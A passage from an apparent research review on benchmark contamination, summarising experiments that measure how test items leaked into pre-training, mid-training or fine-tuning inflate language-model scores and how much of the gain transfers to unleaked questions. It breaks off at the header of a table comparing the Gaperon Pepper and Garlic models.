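Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, planted such a leak while turning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. One version trained on 15,000 clean examples from OpenThoughts3, a public collection of questions with long worked solutions. Another trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks, which made up 27% of its 13,735 examples. A third trained on 1.2 million clean examples. The table gives their accuracy in percent, averaged over 3 or 10 attempts at each question:

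| Benchmark | Questions | 15,000 clean | 10,000 clean plus leak | Difference | 1.2 million clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench (competition mathematics) | 674 | 50.8 | 58.5 | +7.7 | 63.7 |
| Minerva Math (quantitative problems) | 272 | 34.0 | 44.5 | +10.5 | 37.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (the hardest GPQA questions) | 198 | 41.7 | 59.1 | +17.4 | 50.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 92.5 |
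| AIME 2024 | 30 | 29.2 | 40.0 | +10.8 | 62.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 21.7 | 40.0 | +18.3 | 60.0 |
| Average of the six | | 42.5 | 53.3 | +10.8 | 61.2 |

Each year of AIME has only 30 problems, so a rise from 21.7% to 40.0% means solving five or six more. Even with both years pooled, the rise from 25.4% to 40.0% is within the 17 points that chance could produce between two independent scores. AMC has only 40 problems, so its unchanged score is weak evidence that the leak had no effect on it. The gains on the three larger benchmarks exceed what chance could produce, which is about 5 points for OlympiadBench, 8 for Minerva Math and 10 for GPQA Diamond. The average gain is 10 points when all 1,244 questions are weighted equally, so the overall gain does not depend on the small tests.

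The model trained on each leaked question 15 times over five passes through the data but still got most AIME problems wrong, probably because of the length of the solutions used as labels. Most of these benchmarks come with only a short final answer, so Wang and colleagues had the reasoning model QwQ-32B attempt each question up to 64 times and used a correct solution if there was one. A solution could be as long as 32,768 tokens. The fine-tuned model could hardly recite that much text at a temperature of 0.6, so it had to work out much of the answer itself.

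QwQ-32B failed all its attempts at 43% of the Minerva Math questions, and the researchers used an incorrect solution as the label for each of those. Correct solutions might have inflated the score further.

On Minerva Math and GPQA Diamond, the contaminated model beat the model trained on nearly 90 times as many examples, but it scored well below that model on the competition problems. A leaderboard with only the first two benchmarks would have ranked these models in the wrong order.

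The average gain of 10.8 points probably understates the inflation, because the clean model in that comparison was trained on 5,000 more clean examples than the leaked one. Wang and colleagues also trained the same base model on 10,000 clean examples with and without three copies of half the questions from each benchmark. The average score was 38.4% without the leak and 47.2% with it, a gain of 8.8 points. Leaking all the questions raised the average by 14.9 points from the same 38.4% baseline. The AMC score, which had not changed in the other comparison, rose from 63.2% to 74.9%.

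All six benchmarks had leaked, so these scores do not measure transfer to unleaked questions. Wang and colleagues offer indirect evidence of such transfer from several finished reasoning models, which they fine-tuned on only half of each benchmark. The largest average gain was 11.8 points, in an 8B Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but the reported scores do not separate the leaked half from the unleaked half. The models became more confident in their responses to leaked and unleaked questions by similar amounts, though a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate. The researchers suggest that reasoning models absorb the knowledge and the method in a leaked solution instead of memorising its text. Common detection tests, most of which are based on unusual confidence on leaked questions, became unreliable after further training.

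The inflation itself was more durable. After four more passes over clean SFT data, the model trained on half the questions averaged 47.5%, slightly higher than before. (Clean fine-tuning did erase a leak's effect in the code experiment by Yang and colleagues, but that fine-tuning was far more extensive.) After a short run of GRPO on clean problems, the contaminated model averaged 45.6% and an otherwise identical clean model given the same GRPO averaged 40.5%, so about 5 of the 8.8 points of inflation remained.

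Leaking the questions only during GRPO had no consistent effect. Compared with GRPO on clean problems, it lowered the Qwen model's average by 0.8 points and raised a Llama model's by 2.2. These runs were very short by the standards of reasoning models, so they are weak evidence about the effect of longer RL on leaked questions.

### Three exposures, diluted and undiluted

The effect of an SFT leak varies widely between models. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, leaked five benchmarks, one at a time, into ten chat models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They started with 14 candidates and dropped the four that failed any of three detection tests, to reduce the risk that a model had already seen the benchmarks.

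The experiments used GSM8K, 1,000 MMLU questions, ARC-Challenge (school science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and RepliQA (questions about fictional people, places and events). RepliQA came out in December 2024, too late for any of the models to have been trained on it.

Sun and colleagues compared two recipes for fine-tuning a model on leaked test items. The mild recipe makes one pass over a mixture of three copies of the benchmark and 20,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction-following dataset. Leaked items make up between 11% and 17% of this mixture. The intensive recipe makes three passes over the benchmark alone. Both recipes train the model on every test item three times.

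Averaged over the ten models, with the lowest and highest gain in brackets, accuracy rose by this many percentage points:

| Benchmark | Items | Mild | Intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 5.2 (0.9 to 9.6) | 11.2 (2.2 to 40.4) |
| MMLU | 1,000 | 6.9 (2.3 to 15.6) | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.8) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 18.1 (4.2 to 30.2) | 29.6 (13.1 to 53.5) |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 11.5 (0.8 to 37.1) | 17.7 (3.3 to 54.7) |
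| RepliQA | 1,000 | 26.5 (0.8 to 83.1) | 38.4 (1.9 to 92.9) |

The intensive recipe raised scores more than the mild one in all 50 combinations of model and benchmark. In the mild recipe, the last copy of an item may come well before the end of the pass, so the ordinary examples after it probably weaken the leak's effect, as later text does in pre-training. Sun and colleagues intend the mild recipe to imitate a careless leak in pre-training, but its share of leaked data is far too high for that, and it more closely resembles an SFT set with a benchmark mixed in.

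These gains are measured against the original model, which had no extra fine-tuning, so they are not strictly inflation. Some of the improvement may come from getting used to the test format, or from OpenOrca. RepliQA avoids most of this problem, because neither can teach a model facts about fictional people. Yi-1.5-34B gained 92.9 points on it under the intensive recipe, so it can't have scored more than 7.1% beforehand. It had evidently memorised nearly all of the answers after three exposures.

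Falcon3-10B gained only 1.9 points from the same training. Size does not explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B gained 78.7 points and Qwen2.5-32B gained 39.4. It is therefore risky to estimate a leak's effect on one model from its effect on another, even with the same dose and benchmark. A single model can also distort an average. Without Yi-1.5-6B, which gained 40.4 points on ARC-Challenge, the intensive average for that benchmark would be 7.9.

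The gains also hide losses on individual questions. Under the mild recipe, Vicuna-7B gained 37.1 points on GSM8K but got wrong 22% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, even though it had just trained on their answers. Falcon3-10B gained 0.8 points on GSM8K and lost 11% of its earlier correct answers, so it must have lost nearly as many correct answers as it gained. Some of these changes could be ordinary variation between runs, but a leak that hardly changes the total score may still have changed many individual answers.

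### One, three and five copies

Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, give the clearest measurement of how scores change with the number of leaked copies in the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 8B on OpenOrca mixed with one, three or five copies of a subset of MMLU or TruthfulQA. For each of these models, they fine-tuned a comparison model on the same total number of examples, all from OpenOrca. They tested the models on the leaked questions, on reworded versions of them, and on questions from the same benchmark that had not leaked.

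For MMLU, the accuracy in percent was:

| Model | Copies | Leaked questions | Reworded versions | Unleaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0 | 45.1 | 43.4 | 40.6 |
| Mistral | 1 | 61.7 | 60.1 | 49.2 |
| Mistral | 3 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 47.5 |
| Mistral | 5 | 99.5 | 97.2 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0 | 67.0 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 | 77.5 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 90.5 | 87.2 | 74.4 |
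| Qwen2.5 | 5 | 98.1 | 94.2 | 74.0 |

One copy added 10 to 17 points on the leaked questions, and five copies made the scores nearly perfect. On the unleaked questions, almost all of the gain came with the first copy, and in Mistral the gain shrank a little with further copies. Over-estimation in Mistral therefore grew from 8 points with one copy to 37 with three and 49 with five. In Qwen2.5, it was 4, 16 and 24 points for the same numbers of copies. In Llama 3, it was 4 points with one copy and about 22 with three.

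Transfer also levelled off after the first few copies in the translation experiment, but a gain of 6 to 11 points on unleaked MMLU questions from a single copy is large. The gain probably comes more from practice with the format than from new knowledge, because questions about one MMLU subject seldom teach a model facts about another.

Mistral correctly answered 99.5% of the leaked MMLU questions after training on five copies of each, while Wang and colleagues' model correctly answered 40% of AIME problems after training on each one 15 times. The models and training settings differ, but the difference in label length probably accounts for much of the gap.

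Rewording the leaked questions lowered the contaminated models' scores by only a few points, whereas scores on reworded problems in the MATH experiment fell to the clean baseline. The models here are more than 20 times as large as the largest MATH model, and they can recognise a question by its meaning. They also only have to choose the right option, not continue a memorised solution from an unfamiliar starting point. Sun and colleagues report a compatible result from testing 16 ways of altering test questions without changing their meaning, including synonyms, added context and translation. None gave significantly more protection on every benchmark than leaving the questions unaltered.

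Over-estimation, calculated as inflation minus transfer, can be misleading, as the TruthfulQA results show. With one copy of the leaked questions in the fine-tuning data, Mistral's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 89.0% on those questions (inflation of 60.3 points) and from 26.9% to 86.5% on the unleaked ones (transfer of 59.6 points). Over-estimation was therefore under one point, which would imply that almost all of the gain was a real improvement in truthfulness, even on topics Mistral had never trained on.

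A more plausible explanation is that Mistral learned a pattern in the benchmark, such as where the correct option tends to appear or how cautiously it is worded. Unleaked questions from the same benchmark share such patterns, so testing on them can't reveal the problem, but a different test of truthfulness might. The same shortcut could explain part of the large TruthfulQA gains that Sun and colleagues measured, in which case those gains would not come mainly from recalling leaked answers.

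### Recited programs and rewritten problems

Code offers a stricter test of transfer, because researchers can change the story around a programming problem while keeping the program that solves it. *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite problems from HumanEval and MBPP in this way. In one original problem, the task is to write a function that splits a string at commas or spaces and returns the words. In the rewritten version, the programmer works on a recommendation system and has to break users' posts into keywords. The original reference program would still pass, so a contaminated model that recognised the problem could repeat that program.

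The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B on a quarter, half, three quarters or all of one benchmark. They varied the share of problems that leaked, not the number of copies. They measured pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes all of a problem's tests. As the leaked share grew, pass@1 rose steadily on the leaked benchmark, stayed roughly level on the other benchmark, and showed no comparable rise on the rewritten problems. For example, a model trained on all of HumanEval scored much higher on HumanEval but no better on MBPP.

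Chen and colleagues also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n attempts at a problem pass, they estimate it as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. On the rewritten problems, each attempt gets a different rewriting. The results in percent were:

| Model | Attempts (k) | Original problems, before leak | Original problems, after leak | Rewritten problems, before leak | Rewritten problems, after leak |
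|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 22 | 82 | 17 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 34 | 85 | 26 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 35 | 88 | 31 | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 48 | 89 | 43 | 29 |

With three attempts, the 1B model gained 60 points on the original problems and lost 4 on the rewritten ones. Over-estimation was therefore larger than the inflation. Chance could explain a 4-point drop on a benchmark as small as HumanEval, but both models' scores on the rewritten problems fell, by as much as 14 points.

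The leak also reduced the benefit of extra attempts. Before the leak, going from three attempts to ten raised the 1B model's score on the original problems from 22% to 34%, because different attempts produced different programs. After the leak, the same increase in attempts added only 3 points. A model that recites an answer tends to produce the same program every time, so it usually solves a problem on the first attempt or not at all. The extra attempts also helped less than before on the rewritten problems, so fine-tuning seems to have made the model's programs more alike in general. A test with one attempt per problem would partly hide this loss of variety.

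These models did badly on the rewritten problems, while Mistral and Qwen2.5 did almost as well on the reworded MMLU questions as on the originals. A new scenario changes a problem far more than a paraphrase does, and the answer to these problems is a program, which is longer than the single letter MMLU requires. The rewriting may also have made some problems harder to understand. Chen and colleagues note that some versions contain too much information, and the models scored lower on them even before the leak. Any added difficulty affects the level of the scores but can't explain why they fell further after the leak.

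These comparisons lack a proper control. They set the model fine-tuned on leaked answers against the original model, which had no extra fine-tuning, so the drop on rewritten problems could come from fine-tuning on any few hundred short programs rather than from the leak. A control model fine-tuned on the same number of unleaked problems would show whether the leak caused the drop.

### When the model gets worse elsewhere

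A model that has memorised a whole benchmark can look normal on other tasks because of how training changes it. For each token of the response, the push on the model's output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives to the correct token. At 50% the push is half its maximum, and at 99% it is a hundredth. Once the model knows an answer, further copies therefore change it less. (AdamW, the optimiser in Sun and colleagues' experiments, rescales the updates and cancels part of this effect.)

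Training raises the probability of a particular answer after a particular question, so it may barely change the model's responses to unrelated prompts. Any ordinary examples in the fine-tuning data limit the change further, because they train the model to keep answering other prompts well.

Sun and colleagues checked general ability by measuring perplexity on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, another instruction-following dataset. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 10 means the model typically gives each correct token a probability of 10%, and lower is better. They concluded that perplexity stayed largely stable. Under the mild recipe it improved in 42 of 50 cases, probably because OpenOrca resembles Alpaca. This makes the check lenient, since training on similar text could offset damage to other abilities.

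Under the intensive recipe, perplexity rose in only 2 of 30 cases after training on the three multiple-choice tests, both times slightly, but in 7 of 10 cases after training on GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity rose from 9.2 to 12.9 after training on GSM8K and to 15.1 after training on RepliQA. With the RepliQA training, its typical probability for the correct token fell from about 11% to under 7%.

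RepliQA made perplexity worse in the four smallest models. The RepliQA values listed for the six largest models are identical to those for TruthfulQA, which looks like a copying error, so they can't show whether perplexity also got worse in larger models.

GSM8K and RepliQA require written answers, which give the model more text to imitate in one narrow style. Sun and colleagues also used a maximum learning rate three times as high for these two benchmarks, so either difference could have caused the damage. The other condition for the damage was training without ordinary data. With OpenOrca in the mixture and the same higher learning rate, Llama 3.1 8B reached only 9.8 on GSM8K and 9.7 on RepliQA.

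Perplexity is also a poor measure of whether a model can still solve problems. The code models got worse at the skill their leaked benchmark was meant to measure. DeepSeek-Coder even scored lower on the leaked benchmark, HumanEval, after training on a quarter of it. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had already overfitted to HumanEval, and that a little more training disturbed what it had memorised. But a quarter of HumanEval is only 41 problems, and fine-tuning on so few examples might do more harm than good even to a model that had never seen them.

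Fine-tuning on leaked test questions can fail to raise a model's score if the rest of the data makes the model worse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Training on half of the test questions alone raised its average score from 54.4% to 57.1%, but training on the same questions mixed with clean OpenThoughts3 examples lowered it from 54.4% to 53.7%. The clean examples were probably worse training material than what the model had already learned from. A score that doesn't rise after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the data was free of test questions.

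## The same test set leaked in pre-training and in fine-tuning

Most of the experiments so far leak a test set into only one stage of training, so comparing the stages also means comparing different models, benchmarks and numbers of copies. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli et al., 2024) avoids this by leaking the same test sets into the same model at each stage. The study is early and small, and its only model is GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). But it also trains the model further on non-test examples from the same datasets, a control that much of the later work lacks.

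Three of the tests ask for summaries: CNN/Daily Mail and XSum of news articles, SAMSum of chat conversations. The other two ask questions. SQuAD's are about a passage, and the Children's Book Test (CBT) asks for a word missing from a story. Palavalli and colleagues compared five versions of the model:

- the released model, with no tuning
- fine-tuning on the benchmark's training set
- fine-tuning on the test set itself
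- continued pre-training on the test set, then fine-tuning on the training set
- continued pre-training on unleaked examples from the same dataset, then fine-tuning on the training set (the in-domain control)

The summarisation scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words the output shares with the reference. The question-answering scores are the percentage of answers that match the reference exactly. Each is the mean of three runs on differently shuffled data, with its standard deviation:

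| Test | No tuning | Tuned on training set | Tuned on test set | Test set in continued pre-training | In-domain control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 22.0 ± 0.3 | 27.2 ± 0.5 | 33.6 ± 0.6 | 29.8 ± 0.5 | 29.8 ± 0.5 |
| SAMSum | 11.7 ± 0.1 | 33.0 ± 0.6 | 36.4 ± 0.5 | 34.3 ± 0.5 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| XSum | 12.5 ± 0.1 | 26.3 ± 0.5 | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 26.5 ± 0.5 | 26.4 ± 0.4 |
| SQuAD | 1.2 ± 0.1 | 41.8 ± 1.0 | 55.7 ± 0.9 | 53.4 ± 0.9 | 52.4 ± 0.9 |
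| CBT | 1.2 ± 0.1 | 19.4 ± 1.0 | 54.3 ± 0.9 | 52.1 ± 0.9 | 44.2 ± 0.9 |

With the pre-training leak, scores rose by 11.6 points on SQuAD and 32.7 on CBT. The control gained 10.7 and 24.8 points without seeing any test items, so practice accounts for about 92% of the gain on SQuAD and 76% on CBT. It also accounts for nearly all of the gain on CNN/Daily Mail and about half on SAMSum. XSum scores hardly rose. Subtracting the control's gains leaves 7.9 points on CBT and less than 1 point on each of the other tests. Given the spread between runs, only the CBT difference is clearly more than chance.

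The fine-tuning leak raised scores more than the pre-training leak did on every test. Tuning on the test set added roughly 3 to 4 points over the same control on four of the tests, and 10.1 on CBT. These gains are probably underestimates, because the control had an extra stage of training on the task.

### Altered copies of the test set

Palavalli and colleagues also changed the test items before leaking them into continued pre-training, and made the same changes to the unleaked examples, so each form of leak has its own control. The contaminated model's score minus that control's was:

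| Form of the leak | CNN/Daily Mail | SQuAD | CBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.0 | +0.9 | +7.9 |
| Exact copies scattered among web text | +0.9 | +0.9 | +8.0 |
| GPT-3.5's answers in place of the references | +0.2 | +2.1 | +0.6 |
| Changed format | +0.4 | −3.2 | +1.5 |
| Article or passage removed | −0.5 | −5.9 | +5.7 |
| Extra text added | – | +0.6 | −1.4 |

Differences below about 2 points on the question-answering tests, or 1 point on CNN/Daily Mail, could easily be variation between runs.

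Replacing the reference answers with GPT-3.5's did little harm to scores. The model trained on them reached 52.7% on SQuAD, close to the 53.4% from exact copies, probably because GPT-3.5's answers matched the references about three quarters of the time. Palavalli and colleagues worry about this form of leak because existing filters generally do not detect it. On CNN/Daily Mail, GPT-3.5's summaries produced a higher score than the real references (31.3 against 29.8). Its summaries of unleaked articles did too (31.2), so GPT-3.5's summaries were apparently just good training material.

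The effect of a leak depended heavily on its format. SQuAD questions normally take a free-form answer, and leaking them as a multiple-choice test left the model below its control. When only the XSum summaries leaked, without the articles, the score fell to 24.5, lower than with no continued pre-training. The control also fell, to 24.3, so the format caused the drop rather than the leak. This is consistent with the translation experiment, in which leaking only the reference translations added little.

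The SQuAD result for questions and answers without the passage is harder to explain. Palavalli and colleagues suggest that a mismatch with the test format caused it, but the control had the same mismatch and scored almost 6 points higher.

### Remembering a label and using it

A model may store a test label without using it on the test. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) measured storage and use separately. They pre-trained BERT, an older type of model that learns by filling in hidden words, on 60 million tokens of Wikipedia mixed with copies of SST-5, a set of film reviews labeled for sentiment on a five-point scale. The copies contained 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test items, all with their labels. Magar and Schwartz kept another 1,000 test items out of the data.

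They measured memorisation as how much better the pre-trained model fills in a hidden label on the leaked items than on the unleaked ones. They then fine-tuned the model on the training examples and measured exploitation as the difference in its accuracy between the same two groups. Practice with the task should help both groups equally, so exploitation is close to what the earlier sections call over-estimation.

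With 200 copies, memorisation reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. But with 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, BERT-base's memorisation was 15 points and its exploitation less than 1. Memorisation of 10 points or less never led to exploitation. In the larger BERT model, exploitation began at 300 million tokens of Wikipedia text and grew to between 2 and 4 points as more clean text was added, while in BERT-base it shrank.

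One likely reason for the gap between the two measures is that fine-tuning gives BERT a new output layer, which doesn't directly use what BERT learned about filling in the word for a label. Current models predict the next token both in training and in the test, so a stored answer should be easier to use, at least if the prompt looks the same. But the models that Hidayat and colleagues tested could write out the options of leaked MMLU questions and still choose the wrong one.

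Exploitation can also exceed memorisation, as it did when the leak came in the first third of BERT's pre-training and exploitation reached 17 points. Magar and Schwartz suggest that the model had "implicit" memories that the fill-in test did not reveal. Kocyigit and Yildirim found something similar in models with up to 4 billion parameters, where a gap that had closed before post-training reopened afterwards. Their study is the closest to a repeat on larger models, but they compared benchmark scores before and after post-training and did not test recall of the labels directly.

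The BERT figures come from weak models. After fine-tuning, the 60-million-token model scored 34% on unleaked SST-5 items, compared with 45% for the released BERT-base. Exploitation also depended on the random seed used in fine-tuning. Two of the three seeds with the most exploitation were also among the three with the lowest accuracy on unleaked items.

Practice on in-domain problems can also raise scores in real pre-training, but a leaked test set probably supplies too little of it unless it makes up much of the data, as it did for GPT-2 Large. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of their 1.5-billion-parameter model's pre-training data with synthetic grade-school mathematics problems, which came to 180 million tokens, more than a hundred times the size of the MATH test set. The model became significantly better at new problems of this kind, and slightly better at ones that needed more steps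 than any it had seen. Wei and colleagues inserted 80 million tokens of text, only part of which was test questions, and their contaminated models mostly did no better on unleaked items.

### The size of the dose

The most obvious difference between the stages is the leak's share of the data. The five copies of GSM8K made up about 0.005% of the tokens in Kocyigit and Yildirim's continued pre-training, or 0.007% if its items are as long as the average MATH item. In the fine-tuning set that Wang and colleagues built, leaked items were 27% of the examples, roughly 4,000 to 5,000 times as much. (That compares a share of tokens with a share of examples, which is fair as long as the leaked solutions are about as long as the clean ones.)

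The number of exposures differed far less, since the models trained on each GSM8K question 5 times and on each question in the fine-tuning leak 15 times. The share affects how much other text competes with the leaked item. Wei and colleagues' shorter runs processed about 2 million tokens per update, so a 200-token question made up one ten-thousandth of the text in its update. Magar and Schwartz fine-tuned on 8 examples at a time, so a leaked item would make up an eighth of its batch.

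Smaller batches in pre-training also increased both memorisation and exploitation, which reached 49 and 14 points with 2 examples per batch. But smaller batches mean more updates, so the experiment does not show whether the batch size or the number of updates was responsible.

The total number of leaked copies also matters, even when their share of the training text stays constant. When Magar and Schwartz held the ratio of leaked text to Wikipedia text at one to ten and increased the amount of both, memorisation rose.

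Passes through the data multiply the copies. In a separate experiment, Magar and Schwartz continued the pre-training of the released BERT-base model on a corpus with 10 or 50 copies of SST-5:

| Copies in the data | Passes | Times seen | Exploitation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.7 |

Five passes over 10 copies had nearly the same effect as one pass over 50 copies. Developers often make several passes over a fine-tuning set but only one over most web text, so a model can train on a single leaked line in the fine-tuning data several times. An audit that only counts copies in the file will miss these repeats.

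### Learning rate, position and later training

The learning rate affects both how much a model learns from a leaked item and how much of it the model loses in later training. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) measured both effects in models that learn to retrieve web pages by generating an identifier for each one. A model retained a training pair best when it saw the pair late in training, but while the learning rate was still high enough to learn it.

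The sum of the learning rates of all later updates is a better guide to forgetting than the number of those updates. Some pairs were followed by 5,900 updates, but at such low learning rates that the model retained them as well as pairs it saw later. Weight decay was zero, so the forgetting that occurred came from later updates overwriting what the model had learned.

By that measure, the effect of a leak in supervised fine-tuning is more likely to last than that of a leak in the middle of pre-training. Fine-tuning usually has its own schedule, in which the learning rate rises again before it falls, and often little training follows. After a question leaks in the middle of pre-training, the model still goes through the rest of that stage, much of it at a high learning rate.

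The effect of a leak late in training also depends on the learning rate at that point. *Straight to Zero* (2025) compared learning-rate schedules in pre-training and found that models fit the final batches more closely when the learning rate at the end was higher. When the rate fell steadily to zero, the loss was lowest on batches slightly before the end. Similarly, Magar and Schwartz found that a leak in the last third of BERT's pre-training produced no exploitation when the learning rate fell, but that both exploitation and memorisation were higher when the rate was constant.

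Their finding that early leaks do the most damage contradicts the later experiments, in which early leaks did the least. The length of the runs may explain this. Twenty tokens per parameter would be 2.2 billion tokens for BERT-base, and Magar and Schwartz used 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, less than 3% of that. Their model had very little time to forget anything. (The rule comes from next-token models, so the comparison is rough.)

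*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) varied how often a model saw the same high-quality texts and when its learning rate began to fall. When the rate began to fall earlier, the loss on unseen text got worse after fewer repetitions, possibly because a model fits repeated examples more closely when updates are small and less noisy. If so, several passes over a fine-tuning set at a falling learning rate would favour memorisation, even though each update is small.

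Later clean training also affects the two stages differently. Palavalli and colleagues fine-tuned on the training set after the pre-training leak but not after the fine-tuning leak. This extra clean training may explain some of the gap they found between the two kinds of leak, but their experiment cannot separate its effect from those of the other factors.

### What the loss covers and what the prompt looks like

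In supervised fine-tuning, only the response counts towards the loss, which concentrates the training on the text the model will have to produce.

BERT learns only by predicting hidden words. Its training normally hides 15% of the words, so 100 copies of a test item train it on the label only about 15 times. Magar and Schwartz tested directly how much this matters by hiding the label more often, and memorisation and exploitation both rose.

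For next-token models the difference between the stages is probably smaller, since they predict the label every time. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) compared leaving the questions out of the loss with including them, in a late phase of pre-training on question-answer data. The average benchmark score was 49.14 without the questions and 48.77 with them. This comparison measured ordinary learning rather than recall from a leak, but it gives no reason to think that leaving questions out of the loss explains much of the gap between the stages. It may matter more for detecting leaks. Wu and colleagues did this by asking models to complete the wording of a question, which a model may never have learned to do if the question did not count towards the loss.

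How closely the test prompt matches the leaked text appears to matter more. Wei and colleagues inserted short biographies into pre-training data and then asked their models for personal details. After training on 16 copies of each biography, their 8B model was close to 100% accurate if the prompt repeated the rest of the biography, but much less accurate if it gave only a name. Models they trained on paraphrased MMLU questions could not answer the original questions. By contrast, the larger chat models that Chai and colleagues fine-tuned on leaked questions did almost as well on reworded versions.

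Fine-tuning data usually has the same layout as the test, with a question followed by a response. On the web, the answer may be elsewhere on the page or in an answer key on a different page. But when researchers plant leaks in pre-training data, they often use the exact format of the test prompt, as Kocyigit and Yildirim did. This gives the planted leak an advantage that a leak from the web would often lack.

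### Stand-ins for pre-training

Many results about "pre-training" leaks do not come from full pre-training. The reason is cost. Bordt and Pawelczyk needed 15 days on a machine with eight H100 processors to train their 1.5B model at seven times its standard length. By their estimate, a 7B model would need several weeks on 16 such machines. Researchers have planted leaks in four ways:

| Method | Studies | Largest model |
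|---|---|---|
| Pre-training from random weights | Magar and Schwartz; Jiang and colleagues; Schaeffer and colleagues; Bordt and colleagues; Bordt and Pawelczyk; Wei and colleagues | 8B |
| Branching off from an unfinished checkpoint | Kocyigit and colleagues; Bordt and colleagues (OLMo) | 8B |
| Continued pre-training of a finished model | Palavalli and colleagues; Hidayat and colleagues; Kocyigit and Yildirim | 8B |
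| Fine-tuning as an imitation of pre-training | Sun and colleagues (mild recipe) | 34B |

Branching is the closest substitute, and it cut the translation experiment's total training budget by more than half. The leaked test set still appears in the middle of an ordinary training run, followed by ordinary text.

Continued pre-training of a finished model changes more. The leak comes after everything else the model has learned, which tends to exaggerate the leak's effect. Palavalli and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and Kocyigit and Yildirim tried to limit it by adding 23 billion clean tokens after the leak. But their low learning rate reduced how much those tokens could overwrite, and probably also how much the model learned from the leak, so the net effect is hard to predict.

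Earlier leaks in the released model have the opposite effect. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* argues that any earlier exposure affects the clean and contaminated versions of a model alike. Both versions do start from the same exposure, but it also affects how much further copies can add to the contaminated version's score.

Fine-tuning is the least faithful substitute because it changes the share of leaked data, the number of passes and the loss all at once. The number of passes can determine whether an effect appears at all. *Soft Contamination* estimated leak rates from training data and reproduced them in a fine-tuning set, with 500 leaked examples among 10,000. For Olmo 3, a difference on unseen items appeared after ten passes but not after five.

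Pre-training from random weights avoids these problems but restricts most researchers to small models. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, the effect of a leak grew with model size between 179 million and 2.7 billion parameters, so results from the smallest models are likely to understate the effect in larger ones. The smallest models may also be unable to do the task at all, like the MATH models.

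Most of the experiment's shortcuts make the pre-training leak resemble a fine-tuning leak, because the test data comes late, in large amounts and in the format of the test. Even so, GPT-2 Large gained more from the fine-tuning leak. The gap would probably be wider if the pre-training leak were a few copies scattered through trillions of tokens of web text.

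## Test sets in the last phase of pre-training

Many developers end pre-training with a short phase called mid-training or annealing. During this phase, textbooks, mathematics, code and question-and-answer collections replace part of the web text, and the learning rate is usually low or falling.

As with an early leak, a model that meets test items in this phase still learns to predict every token, including the questions, and still trains on ordinary documents alongside them. But as in fine-tuning, benchmarks can take up a large share of this short phase, the model may go over the same items many times, and little training follows in which the effect could fade.

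The way developers select text for this phase can also concentrate leaks. *Gaperon* describes a test of four quality classifiers, small models that developers use to pick out the best web pages. The researchers mixed 35 questions from MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA, each with its solution, into 99,965 web documents and ranked the whole collection with each classifier. The DCLM classifier, which helped select the training data for OLMo 2, put every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. A developer who kept only that top 5% would make those items about 20 times as common in the remaining text. This classifier was trained to favour instruction data and simple explanations from a question-and-answer forum, so its high ranking of solved exam questions is not surprising. The researchers trained their own classifier to judge general writing quality, and it did not noticeably favour the benchmark items.

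### Young, Pepper and Garlic

The same researchers, at the French institute Inria, deliberately leaked test sets into the last phase of pre-training. They released their French-English models in October 2025 with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, each in three versions named Young, Pepper and Garlic.

The 8B Young model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly filtered web text. Its training then continued for 400 billion tokens on a mix that included the training sets of more than 40 benchmarks, at about 0.7% of the tokens. At that point the run split. Pepper trained for its last 100 billion tokens on a mix with about 20% instruction-like data and a similarly small share of benchmark training sets. Garlic spent its last 100 billion tokens on a mix that also contained the test sets. (The model card, Inria's *Gaperon-Garlic-1125-8B*, has Garlic starting from a later Pepper checkpoint, but the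 token counts fit the account given here.)

According to Inria's *Gaperon-Garlic-1125-24B*, the leaked collection makes up about half of the final mix for both the released 8B model and the largest one. The researchers shuffled the answer options where they could, so that a memorised letter would not always be right.

Pepper is a close but imperfect control for Garlic. It may also have trained on some test questions, because the researchers chose not to remove accidental leaks from their web data. The leaked collection also contains the benchmarks' training sets, so Garlic trained on far more legitimate benchmark examples than Pepper did. Some of the difference between their scores would therefore remain even without the test items.

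With five solved examples in each prompt, the scores in percent were:

| Benchmark | 8B Pepper | 8B Garlic | Difference | 24B Pepper | 24B Garlic | Difference |
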